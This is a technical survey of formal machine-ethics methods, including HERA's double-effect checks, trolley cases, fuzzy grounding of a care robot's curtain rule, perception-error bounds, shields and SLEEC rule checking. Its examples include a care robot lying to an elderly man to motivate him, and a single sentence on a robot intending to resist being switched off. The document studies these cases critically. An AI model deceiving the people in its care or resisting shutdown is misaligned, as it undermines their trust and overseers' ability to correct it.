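HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a software library that judges actions by several ethical principles. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe each situation with a *causal agency model*. In one of their examples, a care robot wants Mr Smith, who is elderly and unmotivated, to exercise. It tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. This is a lie, but he believes it, exercises and becomes healthy. The model has five parts:

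- **Actions:** the robot lies or refrains from lying.
- **Consequences:** Mr Smith has a false belief, is motivated, exercises and is healthy.
- **Equations:** false belief := lie; motivated := false belief; exercises := motivated; healthy := exercises.
- **Utilities:** −1 for the false belief, +5 for health and −5 for ill health.
- **Intentions:** if the robot lies, it intends the lie and Mr Smith's health.

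The sign := means that the left side is true exactly when the right side is. The equations must not be circular, so the program can work out all the consequences in order once it is given the robot's action.

The program also uses the equations to find causes. One fact is a *but-for cause* of another if both are true and the second would have been false without the first. To test whether the false belief is a but-for cause of Mr Smith's health, the program keeps the robot's lie, sets the belief to false, and recalculates everything that depends on the belief. Mr Smith is then unmotivated, does not exercise and is not healthy, so the belief is a but-for cause of his health.

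HERA permits an action under the doctrine of double effect if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself is not bad: u(action) ≥ 0.
2. The agent intends nothing bad: u(c) ≥ 0 for every intended consequence c.
3. The agent intends something good: u(c) > 0 for at least one intended consequence c.
4. No bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one.
5. The utilities of everything the action causes add up to more than zero.

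The robot's lie fails only the fourth condition, because the false belief is bad and the robot uses it to make Mr Smith healthy. HERA's prototype robot, IMMANUEL, can give this as its reason for judging the lie wrong.

The fifth condition, as HERA formalises it, is weaker than the traditional doctrine, which requires a "proportionately grave" reason for allowing the harm. A rescue that saves six people and kills five as a side effect would pass.

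### Two cases with the same numbers

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) applies similar definitions to two well-known thought experiments. In both, a runaway tram is about to kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can pull a lever that diverts the tram onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a bridge, so that his body stops the tram.

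Both cases have the same utilities, which are 5 if the five people live and −5 if they die, and 1 if the one man lives and −1 if he dies. Acting therefore leads to a total utility of 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing leads to 1 − 5 = −4.

To find out whether the man's death is a means, the program removes it from the effects and runs the model again. In the switch case, the tram still goes down the side track and the five still live, so his death is a side effect. In the footbridge model, the man is either "on the bridge" or "dead on the track". Without the second fact he stays on the bridge, nothing stops the tram and the five die, so his death is a means. The program can run the same models under other principles:

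| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: reach the best available outcome | Permitted | Permitted |
| Duty-based: do nothing that is bad in itself | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Do no harm: cause no harm that inaction would avoid | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden |

The utilitarian principle also forbids doing nothing in both cases. Lindner and colleagues also formalise a version of Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, under which a robot may neither cause harm nor allow harm it could prevent. This principle forbids every option, because somebody dies whatever the agent does, and the agent could have prevented that death by choosing differently.

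The duty-based principle and double effect agree about both actions, but for different reasons. The modellers gave pushing a utility of −1 and pulling the lever a utility of 0, and the duty-based principle depends only on these values. If they had given pushing a 0 as well, the duty-based principle would permit it, but double effect would still forbid it because the program derives from the causal model that the man's death is a means.

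HERA's developers do not try to decide which principle is right. They suggest that an action permitted by several principles is likely to be acceptable to more people, and that a robot can hesitate and ask a human when its principles conflict.

The but-for test gives an implausible result in another of HERA's examples. An overloaded boat is about to sink, and the crew can save three people by throwing the biggest person overboard. That person would drown anyway if the boat sank, so throwing them overboard is not a but-for cause of their death, and double effect permits it. Most people would say that killing someone who is about to die anyway does cause their death. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern has developed more elaborate definitions of causation to deal with such cases, but HERA uses the but-for test.

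### Separating facts from values

Some earlier programs avoided causal reasoning by stating outright that a particular action was an intentional killing. The programmer had then already made the moral judgement. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, wanted the program to work out such judgements for itself. They divided the task among four models, which they wrote in answer set programming:

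- The **action model** works out what happens over time. It uses the *event calculus*, a logic in which events start and end *fluents*, facts that can change. A fluent normally stays true until an event ends it.
- The **causal model** traces chains from events to the fluents they start, and from those fluents to the further events they make possible.
- The **model of the Good** determines which events are good or bad, and by how much.
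- The **model of the Right** uses this information to decide which actions are permissible.

The action and causal models contain no ethics, so a user can change the ethical theory without describing the situation again. Within the model of the Right, the means condition becomes a rule that forbids an action if it causes a bad event that in turn causes a good one:

```
forbidden(A) :- causes(A,E1), bad(E1), causes(E1,E2), good(E2).
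```

This version is simplified. The full program also forbids actions that are bad in themselves or do more harm than good. It equates intending an event with using it as a means, so it does not represent intentions separately.

Berreby and colleagues test the framework on a doctor who must choose among three experimental treatments. The Gamma treatment cures the most patients, but 30 of those it cures survive only because they receive organs from the 30 it kills. The researchers try two definitions of the good. The first is helpfulness, so a cure counts for the treatment, a death counts against it and an unchanged patient counts neither way. The second is respect for the right to life, so any event that involves people without violating that right counts as good, including leaving a patient unchanged.

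| For every 100 patients | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured, died, unchanged | 15, 20, 65 | 30, 25, 45 | 50, 30, 20 |
| Total if the good is helpfulness | −5 | 5 | 20 |
| Total if the good is the right to life | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Utilitarian choice (helpfulness) | | | Permitted |
| Utilitarian choice (right to life) | Permitted | | |
| Double effect (helpfulness) | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
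| Double effect (right to life) | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |

Changing the definition of the good switches the utilitarian choice from Gamma to Alpha, which kills more people than it cures. This is a reason to be suspicious of the rights-based definition, under which a sugar pill that left all 100 patients unchanged would score 100 and beat all three treatments. Double effect forbids Gamma under both definitions, because the deaths provide the organs.

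This causal model would also handle the overloaded boat differently from HERA. The crew's action counts as a cause of the drowning even though the person would have drowned anyway, because causation in this model does not depend on what would have happened otherwise.

### Adding beliefs and intentions

Two agents can do the same thing with different intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, imagine two self-driving systems that must each hit either a dog or a person, and both hit the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other system complies with the doctrine, although both have the same options and utilities.

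Govindarajulu and Bringsjord express this difference in the *deontic cognitive event calculus*, which adds operators for knowledge, belief, desire, intention and obligation to the event calculus. For example, I(a, t, φ) means that agent a intends φ at time t.

These operators need special rules because ordinary logic lets one replace a name with any other name for the same thing. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but does not know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" were an ordinary predicate, one could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer, which contradicts the assumption. The calculus blocks this replacement inside statements about what someone knows.

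Its version of double effect requires four things of an action:

- The agent has no duty to refrain from it.
- Its net utility exceeds a chosen threshold.
- The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones.
- No bad effect is a means to a good one.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also want to require that the agent prefer not to be in the situation at all, but they omit this condition because it is hard to formalise.

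In their trolley cases, two people are in danger and the agent can save them at the expense of a third. The agent's intention to save them follows from its knowledge of the situation, its belief that it ought to save them, and the fact that it ought to. The program tests whether the third person's death is a means of saving the two by removing every formula that mentions that person. The two still survive in the switch case, but in the footbridge case nothing stops the trolley. Pushing the third person fails only this last condition, that the death must not be a means. The program took about a second or less for each simulation and each set of checks.

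A program can apply these conditions only if it has access to the agent's intentions, which is a serious limitation for systems that learn. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that nobody can verify a complete black box this way. An inspector could ask the system what it intends, but would then have to trust its answer. The inspector also cannot simply infer intentions from utilities. Most people would value winning a million dollars but do not intend to win it, because they know it is out of reach.

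HERA's modellers list each action's intentions by hand. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) instead defines intention in terms of the agent's own beliefs about cause and effect. A robot that wants to fetch coffee can then intend the steps it believes are necessary, such as getting coffee beans. These can include undesirable steps, such as resisting anyone who tries to switch it off first.

The same calculus can represent other parts of ethics. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) mentions models of virtue ethics and of *akrasia*, or giving in to temptation against one's own principles. Like other expressive logics, the calculus is hard to automate. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) uses a related calculus for an agent that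 must make an ethical decision after receiving conflicting reports from other agents.

### Judging whole plans

Robots usually carry out plans with many steps, and judging each step by itself can give the wrong answer. A utilitarian would accept a small loss now for a large gain later, but a program that judged only the first step would forbid it. In their work on action plans, Lindner and colleagues therefore judge the plan as a whole, mostly by its final state. The drawback is that a harm the plan repairs before the end doesn't count unless the modeller adds a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true.

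They also prove how hard it is to judge a plan under each principle:

| Principle | Difficulty of judging a given plan |
|---|---|
| Duty-based | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm; double effect | coNP-complete |
| Utilitarian; Asimov's first law | PSPACE-complete |

Under the duty-based principle, the program only has to look at each action once, but for double effect it has to consider combinations of effects. Suppose a plan turns on an electric light and lights a candle so that someone can see an object. The object stays visible if either source of light is removed, so a program that removed them only one at a time would wrongly conclude that lighting the room was not a means to seeing the object. It also has to try removing both. A plan with 30 relevant effects has more than a billion such combinations, and in the worst case the problem is as hard as working out what follows from a set of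 rules with exceptions.

The utilitarian principle is probably even harder to check, because the program has to compare the plan's outcome with every outcome another plan could reach. PSPACE-complete problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but all known methods for solving them can take exponential time. These are worst-case results, and a household robot's plans may be short enough to check. Still, the utilitarian principle, which is the simplest to state for a single action, can be among the hardest to compute for a plan.

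### How the description changes the verdict

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a problem that arose in building a smart home that followed the doctrine of double effect. When there was a fire at night, the home could turn on the lights and try to evacuate people. The developers assigned a utility of 10 to people's safety and −1 to having the lights on, because lights use electricity. They expected the home to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone, but it classified this as impermissible.

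The program had followed its rules correctly. People had to see to leave, and they needed the lights on to see, so the lights were a means to safety. Their negative utility made them a bad means. The doctrine of double effect forbids bad means however small the harm and however large the benefit, so a loss of 1 ruled out the action despite a gain of 10.

The developers could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards keeping the scenario the same but describing the electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then be neutral, and using electricity would be a side effect, since it does not help anyone to leave.

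One could reply that the modellers misapplied the doctrine of double effect by putting electricity use, which is a drawback but hardly a moral wrong, on the same scale as moral wrongs. The same mistake seems to affect a military example in *Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018). A drone can block a missile that threatens civilians, but this will destroy the drone. Or it can protect an important factory by continuing its mission and destroying the missile launcher, but then the civilians will come to harm. The model counts the drone's destruction as a negative fact. Because that destruction is also the means of saving the civilians, double effect forbids the drone to sacrifice itself. Bonnemains and colleagues themselves ask whether people shouldn't expect a machine to do so.

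The verdict on letting the civilians come to harm depends on which of two plausible rules the modellers use to extend "proportionate" from single facts to sets of facts. They assume that this harm is proportionate to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. If each harm needs only one benefit that justifies it, the drone may continue its mission. If every benefit has to be important enough to justify some harm, the drone may not continue, because keeping it intact is not important enough.

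The footbridge verdict also depends on how the facts are worded. The model uses a single fact, "dead on the track". If the modeller splits it into "on the track" and "dead", the program can remove the man's death and the five still survive, because his body stops the tram whether or not he dies. His death is then a side effect, and only the −1 for pushing still forbids the action. Philosophers call this the *closeness problem*, because the harm is so close to the means that separating them looks like a trick.

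This trick does not work on Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test, which removes everything that mentions the man, including his presence on the track. But the test can make the opposite error and count a side effect as a means. If a bystander sprains a wrist while pulling the lever, removing everything that mentions the bystander also removes the rescue, so the sprain counts as a means of saving people. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and give a similar example, in which a bat breaks a window and both events involve the window.

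Modellers also have to decide whether doing nothing can cause harm, as when a care robot leaves someone lying on the floor. In HERA, refraining has no direct consequences, so double effect does not apply to it. Bonnemains and colleagues treat doing nothing as a decision like any other, and in the footbridge case their version of double effect rules out both pushing the man and letting the five die. Omissions can also be causes in Olson's logic for Kant's universal law test, though Olson notes that philosophers still dispute this.

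### Where the utilities come from

All these methods require a way to tell good from bad, and most also require a way to measure how good or bad something is. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assume that a utility function exists, and note that learning one can be very hard. Berreby and colleagues calculate each effect's weight by multiplying the number of people affected, the weight of their group and the weight of the value or right involved. This makes it clear what went into the total, but someone still has to decide whether, for example, a child's life should have a higher weight than an adult's.

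Bonnemains and colleagues rank kinds of facts instead of using numbers, placing human lives above goods. Their utilitarian principle needs this ranking to choose between the drone's options, and with it requires the drone to protect the civilians. The drawback is that any fact in the higher category outweighs all the facts in the lower one, whatever their size, so a small injury would count for more than the loss of every factory in the country.

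A robot could also learn what people value. Lindner and colleagues give HERA several models with different utilities and assign a probability to each model. In a toy example, the robot starts with no information about whether cakes and deaths are good or bad, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25. After it sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, the probability that cakes are good and deaths are bad rises to 0.64. Its confidence that baking a cake is permissible under the utilitarian principle rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

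The robot learns only whether cakes and deaths are good or bad, because the modellers have already decided that three deaths count three times as much as a cake. They also assume that people are four times as likely to praise good things as other things, so a robot among people who praised cruelty would learn that cruelty was good.

### What explicit models expose

Bonnemains and colleagues list many points at which the designer's views enter their models, including the choice of facts, the nature of each decision and the meaning of "proportionate". They do not see this as a reason to give up formal models. Any system that makes such decisions depends on similar choices, and in a formal model readers can at least see where they are. For example, critics can point to the rule that counts unchanged patients as a benefit if they object to the doctor's choice of Alpha, or to the −1 if they object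 to the smart home.

People can examine a choice directly and still miss its consequences. This can happen even with a model like Dennis and Fisher's, which fits on half a page and was developed by experts who wrote the rules themselves. Dennis and Fisher conclude that stakeholders' approval of a model is not enough to establish that it reflects the stakeholders' values. One remedy is to check the model's behaviour in particular situations, for instance whether the home evacuates people in every fire, both by day and at night, when they need the lights.

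## Connecting vague words and sensor readings to symbols

A program that reasons from the curtain rule starts with facts such as "the user is highly distressed", which the system has to derive from a camera image, a voice or a pulse. If those facts are wrong, the program chooses the wrong action even though its reasoning is correct. *Grounding* is the link between a symbol and whatever makes it true. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem, which Stevan Harnad named in 1990, as connecting low-level perceptual data with high-level concepts. To ground "highly distressed", people have to decide what the phrase covers, and engineers have to build a detector for it.

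### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that legal terms have an *open texture*: a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of doubt. *Metis AI* (2026) extends the idea to any task where a norm does not determine how it applies to new cases. A user in a winter coat is dressed and one stepping out of the shower is not, but the curtain rule does not settle what to do when the user is wearing a bath towel or a hospital gown that ties at the back.

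Better sensors would not settle whether a person wearing a towel is dressed. Philosophers largely agree that borderline cases make a term vague, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports, and no investigation can resolve such cases. Someone can measure a man at exactly 1.8 metres and still not know whether to call him tall. Adding a middle category such as "partly dressed" does not solve the problem, because its boundaries are also unclear.

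Since the robot has to do something, somebody must stipulate an answer. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) distinguishes ordinary norms from *constitutive* norms, under which one thing counts as another, such as "a T-shirt with trousers counts as dressed." A constitutive norm can change what the robot ought to do as much as another "unless" clause would, even though it may look like a technical setting.

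### The fuzzy method, step by step

Fuzzy logic lets a statement be partly true, with a degree of truth from 0 (totally false) to 1 (totally true). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*, a natural choice is to give "A and B" the lower of A's and B's degrees and "A or B" the higher. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi use such degrees to ground both conditions of the curtain rule.

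For dress, the user rates each kind of clothing:

| Clothing | Degree |
|---|---|
| Dress | 1 |
| Nightgown or robe | 0.8 |
| Trousers or skirt | 0.5 |
| T-shirt or shirt | 0.4 |
| Socks, hat or belt | 0.1 |
| Jewellery or sunglasses | 0 |

The user also sets a threshold, here 0.8. The program takes the highest rating within each kind of clothing, so a second pair of socks adds nothing, and then sums these ratings. A T-shirt and trousers give 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, which passes the threshold, so the user counts as dressed. A nightgown alone is just enough to pass, but trousers alone are not.

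If the program took the highest rating overall, as a fuzzy "or" would, instead of adding ratings, the T-shirt and trousers would score 0.5 and the user would count as undressed. However, the published algorithm adds only distinct ratings. If a user rated tops and bottoms at 0.5 each, wearing both would still score 0.5, so the robot would refuse to open the curtains for someone in a shirt and trousers.

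For distress, the inputs are age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature, and the calculation has five steps:

1. **Membership functions** turn each reading into degrees. For a 40-year-old, a heart rate below 60 is low, one from 90 to 153 is medium and one above 180 is high, with straight slopes in between. A rate of 162 is a third of the way from 153 to 180, so it is high to degree 0.33 and medium to degree 0.67.
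2. **Rules** connect combinations of levels to a level of distress. For example, if the user is old and the other three readings are high, distress is high.
3. **The minimum** gives each rule its strength. If its four conditions hold to degrees 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7, the rule has a strength of 0.6.
4. **Averaging** produces one number. Low, medium and high distress have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the program averages them, weighting each rule by its strength. If one rule for high distress has strength 0.6 and one for medium distress has strength 0.4, the score is (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.68.
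5. **A threshold** of 0.6 turns the score back into yes or no.

In Assadi and Inverardi's example, a score of 0.635 means the user is highly distressed, so the robot opens the curtains even if the user is undressed. They don't show how they calculated the score. They also count 3⁵ = 243 possible rules, but four inputs with three levels each have only 3⁴ = 81 combinations. They seem to have also counted the output's three levels, although each combination needs only one. Someone would still have to choose an output level for all 81 combinations, and the paper gives only one of these rules.

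### Who sets the numbers

The user supplies the clothing ratings, so the same rule can produce different behaviour for two people with different customs. This is the most attractive part of the method. The developers supply the distress numbers without the user's input.

Assadi and Inverardi justify the threshold of 0.6 by saying high distress dominates above it. But by their formula, medium and high distress have equal weight at 0.65, halfway between 0.5 and 0.8. If no rule for low distress applies, a score of 0.635 means medium distress has 55% of the weight and high distress 45%. With a threshold of 0.65, the robot would keep the curtains closed for the same user with the same readings.

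The heart-rate bands, which come from a Harvard health page, are also doubtful. They match common guidance on *exercise* for a 40-year-old, with an estimated maximum of 180 beats a minute and a target zone between 50% and 85% of that. Under these bands, a terrified person sitting still with a pulse of 140 would have only a medium heart rate. Townsend and colleagues imagined a robot that instead listens to speech and watches facial expressions. It would probably notice a user who weeps with a steady pulse, whose distress would not show in the vital signs, and it would be less likely to mistake a fever for distress.

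Only people can judge which detector is closer to what the stakeholders meant, and Assadi and Inverardi report no trial with users. Such a trial could use *voting semantics*, which interprets a degree of truth as the share of people who accept the statement. If 60 of 100 carers who watched a recording called the user highly distressed, the degree would be 0.6. This would give the number a meaning that others could check, but it would not determine how many carers must agree before a robot exposes someone to the street.

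The stakeholders settled the conflict between privacy and the user's wishes and health when they wrote that high distress overrides privacy. The score determines only whether the override applies. Assadi and Inverardi present the method as a way to address ethical dilemmas, since it balances these interests, but the dressing test reduces privacy to yes or no. The override therefore requires the same distress score for a naked user as for one who lacks only a shirt. A method that balanced the interests would require more distress for the naked user, and somebody would have to decide how much more. A carer who sees "0.635, open" would have no reason to suspect that anyone had made such a choice.

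### Degrees of truth and probabilities of error

Suppose the robot has a perfect view of a user in a bath towel, and "dressed" is true to degree 0.5. Now suppose the user is behind a screen, either fully dressed or naked, and the robot considers both equally likely. The robot could store 0.5 in both cases, but only the second number reflects missing information, which the robot could get by looking behind the screen.

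Degrees of truth and probabilities also follow different arithmetic. In fuzzy logic, the degree of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of its parts. Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera (2021) point out in *Notes to Fuzzy Logic* that probabilities do not work this way. If "dressed" and "calm" each have degree 0.5, their conjunction has degree 0.5 under the minimum rule. If each has probability 0.5, the probability of both could be anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on how often they occur together. With the usual negation, "dressed and not dressed" has degree 0.5 for the user in the towel, which suits a borderline case, but probability 0 for the user behind the screen.

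In a real distress detector, the sensor readings are noisy and the word "distress" is vague. Assadi and Inverardi's score represents only the vagueness, so if the blood-pressure cuff slips, the program computes an equally precise score from the false reading.

*NAEL* (Lerma and Peñaloza, 2025) proposes an ethical logic that records belief, disbelief and uncertainty as three numbers adding up to 1. Strong but evenly divided evidence would give (0.5, 0.5, 0), and no evidence would give (0, 0, 1). This distinguishes conflicting evidence from missing evidence, but a designer still has to decide how uncertainty should affect the agent's decisions. In the paper's example, an agent shares out water during a drought and may lower a community's priority if the data about it are uncertain. A village could then get less water because its sensors are broken, and one could argue just as easily for raising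 its priority instead.

### How perception errors limit a proof

Suppose a prover has established that the robot never opens the curtains when `userUndressed` is true and `highlyDistressed` is false. The proof is about the symbols, so what it implies for an actual person depends on how accurately the sensors set them. Suppose, for illustration, that the camera mistakes an undressed user for a dressed one 2% of the time, that the detector reports high distress in a calm user 5% of the time, and that these errors are independent.

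When a calm, undressed user asks for the curtains to be opened, either mistake is enough to open them:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069

So the robot exposes the user in about 7% of such requests. Over ten requests, the chance of at least one exposure is 1 − 0.931¹⁰, or about 51%. If both errors were ten times rarer, the chance over ten requests would fall to about 7%. The proof is valid in all these cases, and the robot never breaks the rule in the situation its symbols describe.

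Errors are probably not independent for an individual user. If the camera misclassifies beige underwear as clothing, it will make the same error every morning for a person who wears it, even while its average accuracy across all users stays excellent.

An engineer could make the guarantee true again by rewriting the rule to say "when the robot *believes* that the user is undressed". *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) combines norms with a logic of belief, so that whether a norm applies can depend on what an agent believes. This is a sensible way to describe how an agent chooses, and it helps separate reasoning faults from perception faults. But a robot that opened the curtains because it wrongly believed the user was dressed would have complied fully with the new rule, so the guarantee would not protect the user from such mistakes.

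Another approach makes the robot more cautious when its perception is uncertain. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) studies a shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions at run time. The paper first proves that, with perfect perception, the chance of harm within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ if the shield allows only actions with at most a probability λ of leading to harm and always leaves some action available. This bound grows with the number of steps. When λ is 0.1, it reaches 65% after ten steps.

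To handle imperfect perception, their classifier returns a set of possible states instead of its single best guess. *Conformal prediction* makes the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%, provided that the calibration data resemble the data the system later encounters. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. Scarbro and colleagues tested this on a simulated wheeled robot that stood in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. Raising the chosen probability from 95% to 99.5% made the robot leave the taxiway less often but get stuck with no permitted action more often. They leave an overall guarantee for imperfect perception to future work.

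This would be a serious problem for the curtain rule. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually stop, but no single action satisfies the curtain rule in every state. If the set contains both "undressed and calm" and "undressed and highly distressed", the rule requires closed curtains in the first state and open curtains in the second. The stakeholders would have to choose a default for when the robot cannot tell which state it is in, and that default would be another ethical requirement.

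The error rates are estimates. If a camera makes no mistakes on 100 test images of undressed people, the true error rate could still be about 3%, at 95% confidence. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, therefore give the shield a range for each rate. They guarantee that, if the true rates lie within the ranges, every permitted action meets a stated level of safety over a limited number of steps, with high probability over the training data. The method improved safety in four case studies, but the version with the guarantee was too slow for the largest models. Different lighting or a new kind of hospital gown could push the true rates outside the ranges. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) notes that many methods of this general kind do not, and often cannot, prove that their model of a detector is conservative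 enough for the physical world.

### Neural networks that supply the predicates

Most designers would use a neural network to decide whether a user is dressed. In a *neurosymbolic* system, the network estimates the truth of symbols such as `dressed`, and a logical component draws conclusions from them. People can inspect this reasoning, but naming a symbol `dressed` does not guarantee that it represents whether the user is dressed.

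Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If engineers train the network only on whether the car should stop, it may learn to set `red_light` to true for pedestrians as well, since stopping is correct either way. They call this a *reasoning shortcut*. The shortcut does no harm until the engineers reuse the same symbols with a rule that lets a vehicle pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrians are on the road. When a pedestrian is on the road in an emergency, the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the rule lets the vehicle drive on towards the person.

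The curtain rule has the same weakness. Once the user has asked, the robot should open the curtains if the user is dressed or highly distressed. A network trained only on whether to open them could learn to set `dressed` to true for every distressed user, even those who were undressed, and still get every training case right. If the stakeholders later removed the exception for distress, the robot would still open the curtains for undressed users who were distressed. It would explain that they were dressed, and a verification tool that relied on the same symbol would not detect the error.

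The most direct remedy is to label each concept in the training data, which is expensive. For this robot, it would also mean collecting pictures of undressed people at home. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, discuss pretrained vision and language models, which can associate a network's internal features with named concepts without hand labelling. These models contain a great deal of information about what words mean, but if they use a word differently from the stakeholders, the symbols will carry the same mismatch. Users can also correct a symbol when they notice it is wrong. Marra and colleagues conclude that a formal guarantee covers what the user intended only if both the specification captures the requirement and the network applies its symbols according to their meanings.

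### Scoring compliance by degrees

The methods so far turn a graded reading into yes or no before the rule applies. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, keep the grades and score compliance itself. Each norm i becomes a function φᵢ, which is zero or positive if an action satisfies the norm and negative if the action violates it, with larger negative values for worse violations. The total deviation is a weighted sum of the violations:

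Ψ = Σ αᵢ · max(0, −φᵢ)

The weight αᵢ is the norm's importance. Because the formula ignores positive values, exemplary safety cannot cancel out a breach of privacy. A filter then replaces the system's planned action u₀ with the action u that minimises (u − u₀)² + ηΨ, where η is the strength of the correction. This method suits norms that people can break slightly or badly, such as keeping a polite distance.

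It suits the curtains less well. Let u be how far the robot opens them, from 0 to 1. The robot was about to open them fully (u = 1), and privacy requires u = 0, so the deviation from the privacy requirement is u. The filter minimises (u − 1)² + ηu, which gives u = 1 − η/2. If η is 1, the robot opens the curtains halfway, which neither protects the user nor grants the request. It keeps them closed only if η is at least 2.

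Batzorig and colleagues also add a penalty for uncertainty, meant to make the system more careful when it cannot confidently classify an action as acceptable. But their penalty is small whenever the classifier is confident, even if it is confident that the action is *unacceptable*, so the system must rely on the deviation Ψ alone to catch those cases.

In their main simulation, four agents crossed a shared space to reach their own goals. Without the filter, they came too close to one another in 18.7% of time steps. Scoring each agent's own conduct only reduced this to 17.9%, because the norm applied to pairs of agents. Adding scores for pairs reduced it to 3.1%, and adding a score for the whole group reduced it to 2.4%, while the share of completed tasks fell from 96.4% to 91.5%.

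The norm in this simulation was a minimum distance, which a program can calculate exactly and nobody disputes. Batzorig and colleagues also intend the framework for fairness and privacy, but they acknowledge that it needs every φᵢ in advance and that real norms may be implicit or contested. A φ for privacy at the window would need something like the clothing ratings and a decision on how much worse it is to be seen naked than in a towel.

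## Checking a set of rules for conflicts and gaps

Even if a robot's sensors set every symbol correctly, the robot may be unable to obey all its rules at once, or may do serious harm without breaking any of them. People reading the rules easily miss these faults because they often involve several rules, a few conditions and the exact timing of events. A rule set without these faults is called *well-formed*. Feng and colleagues developed a method called N-Check that turns each kind of fault into a question for a solver. Their program, LEGOS-SLEEC, applies it to rules written in the SLEEC language.

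### Faults as sets of traces

Some traces obey every rule in a set, and others break at least one. Feng and colleagues write L(Rules) for the set of all traces that obey every rule, and define the faults in terms of it. The obvious test would be whether L(Rules) is empty, but for SLEEC rules it never is. A trace in which nothing happens obeys every rule of the form "when this happens, do that", however badly the rules clash. The program therefore has to ask more specific questions, which these four rules from their examples illustrate:

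```
A  when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
     unless underDressed
B  when OpenCurtainRequest then SignalOpenCurtain
     unless underDressed
C  when SignalOpenCurtain then OpenCurtain within 20 minutes
D  when OpenCurtainRequest then not OpenCurtain within 40 minutes
```

A rule has a *vacuous conflict* if it does not apply in any trace in L(Rules), so whenever the rule applies, the system cannot avoid breaking some rule. If a set contains A and D, A has a vacuous conflict because each time a dressed user asks, the robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes and also leave them closed for 40.

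A rule is *redundant* if removing it adds no new traces to L(Rules). In the set A, B and C, rule A is redundant. When a dressed user asks, B makes the robot signal at once and C makes it open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal, so A's 30-minute limit has no effect. Deleting A would simplify the set, but if somebody later relaxed C to 40 minutes, A's limit would matter again and might have been forgotten.

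The remaining definitions need a description of what people want or fear. For this, Feng and colleagues add a construct to the language called a *fact*, which is a statement that something happens at some point in the trace. If a fact describes a purpose of the system and no trace in L(Rules) contains it, the rules are *overly restrictive*. Suppose that a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and must leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It then has to leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so the rules are overly restrictive if one of its purposes is to stay with a fallen user for half an hour.

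A *concern* is a fact that describes something the system should never do. The rules are *insufficient* against a concern when at least one trace in L(Rules) contains it. Rule A alone is insufficient against the concern that the robot opens the curtains when the user is undressed, because its "unless" cancels the duty to open them but does not forbid opening them.

The logic does not distinguish a purpose from a concern. Feng and colleagues treat the same fact, that a dressed user asks for the curtains to be opened, as a privacy concern in one example and as desirable behaviour in another.

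### From faults to satisfiability

Each of these definitions becomes a list of formulas for the solver:

| Fault | Formulas given to the solver | The fault exists if they are |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict in rule r | All the rules, plus "r applies at some point" | Unsatisfiable |
| Redundancy of rule r | All the rules except r, plus "something breaks r" | Unsatisfiable |
| Excessive restriction | All the rules, plus the purpose | Unsatisfiable |
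| Insufficiency | All the rules, plus the concern | Satisfiable |

The formulas belong to a version of first-order logic in which every event is an object with a time attached. Rules A and D become, in slightly simplified form:

- A: for every request q, if the user is dressed at time(q), there is an opening o with time(q) ≤ time(o) ≤ time(q) + 30.
- D: for every request q, there is no opening o with time(q) ≤ time(o) ≤ time(q) + 40.

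To test A for a vacuous conflict, the program adds the formula "there is a request q, and the user is dressed at time(q)". A requires an opening within 30 minutes of q, but D rules this out, so the three formulas cannot all be satisfied. A further axiom prevents the solver from satisfying them by giving the same measure two values at the same moment.

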